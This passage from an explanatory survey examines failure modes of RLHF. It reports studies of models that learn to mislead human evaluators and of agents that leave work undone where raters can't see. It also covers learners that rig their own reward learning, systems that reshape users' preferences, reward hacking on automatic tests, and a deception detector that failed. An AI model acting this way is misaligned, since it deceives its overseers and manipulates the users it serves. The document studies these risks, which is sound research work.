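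Under one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem can be used to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one where raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average result for the raters. With ten raters that is 10%, and collecting more data doesn't raise it. For example, a method that always follows one rater is strategyproof, but it does badly when the other nine want the opposite.

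They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the system that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Leaving out logarithmic terms, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is

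gain ≤ constant × κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour poorly. Quadrupling n halves the limit. If raters are honest, the system's shortfall from the best possible average is at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and another coverage factor. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

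The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently. This is doubtful for language, where adding detail usually makes an answer longer. The result for honest raters also assumes that the median weight is close to the mean weight when there are many raters. This assumption fails if a minority cares much more than the majority.

Suppose an assistant could add drug interaction warnings to its health answers. Four users would find the warnings slightly annoying and lose 1 each, while a fifth, who takes several medicines, would gain 10.

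| Rule | What the assistant does | True total value |
|---|---|---|
| Add up honest values | Always warns | 6 |
| Add up values, but one annoyed user claims a loss of 10 | Never warns | 0 |
| Follow the median value | Never warns | 0 |
| Let a random user decide each time | Warns a fifth of the time | 1.2 on average |

Adding up people's values gives the best result when everyone is honest, but one person can ruin it by exaggerating. The median and the random choice both prevent this by ignoring how strongly people feel, but that information shows that the warnings are worthwhile.

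*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the last rule in the table, random dictatorship, which picks one user by lottery and follows her answer. It is strategyproof because a user's answer matters only if she is picked, and she then wants it to be her true favourite. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers only rules that don't use chance. The developer can usually avoid running a lottery by training a single model to give each answer about as often as the lottery would.

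Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF comes close to this rule under certain conditions. If the questions in training match those in use, a model fitted to everyone's pooled choices has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a rater at random and copying her choice. If raters also choose their preferred answer every time, the method is strategyproof. If their choices are noisy, a rater who would honestly pick A 60% of the time can make A more common by always picking it.

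In the Borda example, lying about A and C helped B's supporters because the developer picked a single winner from all the scores. If the model instead gives each answer in proportion to its support, the same lie only makes A appear more often in place of C, and these voters prefer C to A. Ordinary RLHF pushes the system towards high-scoring answers, so it may not have this protection.

In theory, a random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, for much the same reason as in the drug-warning example. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Minorities with strong preferences did not oppose lukewarm majorities often enough to cause the worst case. But in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people still ended up worse off than if the model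 had chosen at random. Both papers analyse what strategic raters could do, but neither observed raters doing it.

Other defences try to identify bad raters instead of changing the rule. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives users two answers, one from a model known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer that model's answers. This should catch careless users, but it is less likely to catch someone with an agenda, who can answer honestly on most subjects and lie only about the one she cares about.

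### Answers that only look right

Even if every rater is honest, training can favour answers that seem better than they are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models on reading questions and programming problems, where they could check the answers against a reliable standard.

For the reading questions, 35 people each had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. For the programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts and didn't say whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

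| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar questions | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(Each arrow runs from before RLHF to after it. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.)

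The share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Lack of effort doesn't explain these mistakes, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on earlier ones. When the researchers trained a model directly on correctness, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

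In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the experiment. They found that its code cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can increase its reward only by making its answers sound correct. The experiment's code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

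Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, the full passages and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Both the missing text and the older model may therefore have contributed to the original result.

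They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so they haven't shown that a properly built system wouldn't mislead people. They accept that the incentive exists and that companies have seen its effects in systems trained on users' feedback, such as GPT-4o's flattery. Wen and colleagues' results are best read as evidence of what can happen when a training signal contains almost no information about the truth, and are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

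### When raters see only part of what happened

Missing information is a common problem even without a mistake in the code. A person who judges an assistant's work on a long task may see only its final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF does in such cases. Suppose a rater can't see everything an assistant does when it books a trip:

| What the assistant does | True value | Rater's estimate |
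|---|---|---|
| Does the job well and reports briefly | 10 | 8 |
| Does it less well but documents every step | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Leaves part of it undone where the rater can't see | 6 | 9 |

Training on the rater's judgements favours the third behaviour, which is the worst. If the developer rules that out, training favours the second, which still wastes effort on documents that nobody needs. It favours the best behaviour least because the rater can't see how good it is.

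Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, if the reward model has correctly learned what raters believe. The rater's estimate always equals

true value + overestimate − underestimate

If the behaviour that raters estimate to be best is not truly the best, they must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. The paper calls it deceptive inflation when a system looks better by increasing overestimates, and overjustification when a system reduces underestimates at the expense of the real task. A system can do either without intending to deceive.

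A developer who knows what raters saw, and what they assume about the rest, can sometimes infer the true values from their choices. In other cases this is impossible. For example, if two outcomes always look identical to a rater, her choices can reflect only what she thinks of them on average.

Helping the rater see more is often better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for opposite answers about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges who followed the debate were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. Other methods have an AI model criticise an answer, write tests for it or break the task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues (2024) warned that researchers had tested few of these methods on the kind of subtle errors that mislead people.

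Detecting the problem from inside the model may be harder. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with RLHF, it did little better than chance.

### When a learner can rig what it learns

In the cases so far, the signal misrepresented preferences that stayed the same. A system that acts on what people want while still learning it can also influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change which conclusion it should expect to reach.

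Suppose an assistant plans a holiday for a couple. It can ask either of them where to go, and it then takes that person's answer as its goal. It already knows that the wife will say the beach and the husband will say the mountains. A beach holiday scores 10 if the goal is the beach, a mountain holiday scores 6 if the goal is the mountains, and a holiday that doesn't match the goal scores 0. The husband is at home, but the wife is abroad, and phoning her lowers the score by 1.

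The assistant can score 6 by asking the husband or 10 − 1 = 9 by phoning the wife, so it phones her. It learns nothing from the call, because it already knew what she would say. Compared with asking the husband and booking the beach anyway, the call lowers the score from 10 to 9 if the couple's real goal is the beach, and from 0 to −1 if it is the mountains. The assistant makes the call only because doing so gives it an easier goal.

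A process is unriggable if the chance of reaching each conclusion, as judged at the start, is the same whatever the learner does. Here, the chance of "beach" is 100% if the assistant phones the wife and 0% if it asks the husband, so the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues also define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if its conclusion depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. If the couple wrote down their choice last week and the assistant's goal is to follow that note, the assistant can read the note or guess its contents, but can't alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse is true if the learner considers a wide enough range of possible worlds.

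In a narrow setting, an assistant that can't rig the process may still be able to influence it. Suppose a fair coin decides the holiday, but the assistant chooses whether heads means the beach or the mountains. The chance of the beach is 50% either way, so the assistant can't rig the process. But the goal that results from a particular toss still depends on the assistant's choice.

Ordinary RLHF is fairly safe from rigging while it trains on stored comparisons, because the system can't change judgements raters have already made. But the Pong experiment showed why developers also need new judgements as the system changes. The risk of rigging is greater when the new judgements come from people the system has been talking to for months.

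### Limits on changing people

*Constructive Alignment* cites evidence that digital platforms can influence people on a large scale. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. In another study, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither study tested a system trained with RLHF, and the first measured expressed emotions rather than values.

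Whether a system gains by changing people's preferences depends on whether the developer counts the original preferences or the changed ones. Suppose a user values long articles at 8 and short clips at 5. If an app shows her only clips for a month, she comes to value clips at 9 and articles at 4. The app should show her articles if the developer counts her original preferences. But if the developer counts her preferences at the end of the month, the app scores 9 for showing clips and would have scored only 8 if it had kept showing her articles. Both scores accurately report what she wants at the time.

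*Constructive Alignment* builds on work by Carroll and colleagues, who treat preferences as something a system's actions can change. In their analysis, imitating demonstrations prioritizes people's early preferences, while RLHF prioritizes later ones. One cautious rule would allow only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. But few actions may pass this test, so the system would often have to do nothing.

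*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how a system may change people, instead of trying to prevent all change:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** she should be able to look back and approve of what happened.
- **Bounded influence:** it should not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
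- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The proposal limits influence by measuring the gap between her expected preferences and those she would have had under some baseline, such as a human editor choosing what she sees. If her taste for clips would have risen by 0.5 a week under the baseline but rises by 1 a week with the app, the gap after four weeks is 2. The proposal caps both the gap in any week and the sum of the weekly gaps, which in this example is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.

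The five limits partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An app may change someone so thoroughly that she sincerely approves of the change, so her approval is not enough without a limit on influence. But that limit could also block a good change, such as overcoming an addiction, and the paper admits that its baseline is unsuitable for such cases. It leaves open which baseline and caps to use and how to measure preferences, and it offers no experiment. The choice of baseline is a normative assumption because it determines which changes count as the system's fault.

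A simpler safeguard is to ask people what they want before they start using a system, and to judge the system by those answers, which it can't have influenced. But this would also ignore what people learn from using the system. If someone discovers a love of opera through a music app, her earlier answers would make its opera recommendations seem wrong. A developer could also ask similar people who don't use the app, to account for changes in taste that the app didn't cause.

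### Automatic checks and AI judges

These problems persist without human raters. In the programming experiment, an automatic check rewarded programs during training for passing the two simplest tests. Training increased that reward without making programs much more likely to pass the full set. Wen and colleagues also describe an AI system in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to hit the same targets, and a summariser that produced barely readable text but scored well on an automatic measure.

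People can see at a glance that the boat isn't racing and that the summary is hard to read, so they can often catch the failure when training exploits an automatic score. If training exploits human judgement instead, the faults that remain are the ones people tend to miss, and the developer needs an independent check. Where a thorough check of correctness exists, training on it directly is safer than training on hurried approval.

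An AI judge doesn't have a stake in the result the way a lobby group does, and it can read far more than a rater can in three minutes. But the reward models in the reading experiment were AI judges too, and a confidently worded argument could raise the scores they gave even if it was false. People can also try to influence a system trained on AI feedback by influencing its written principles instead of the ratings.

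Records of what people do are no safer from manipulation than records of what they say. A user's viewing history would wrongly reward the app that changed her taste for clips, just as her ratings would. Asking her gives the developer another chance to notice the change, because she may say she wishes she still read long articles.
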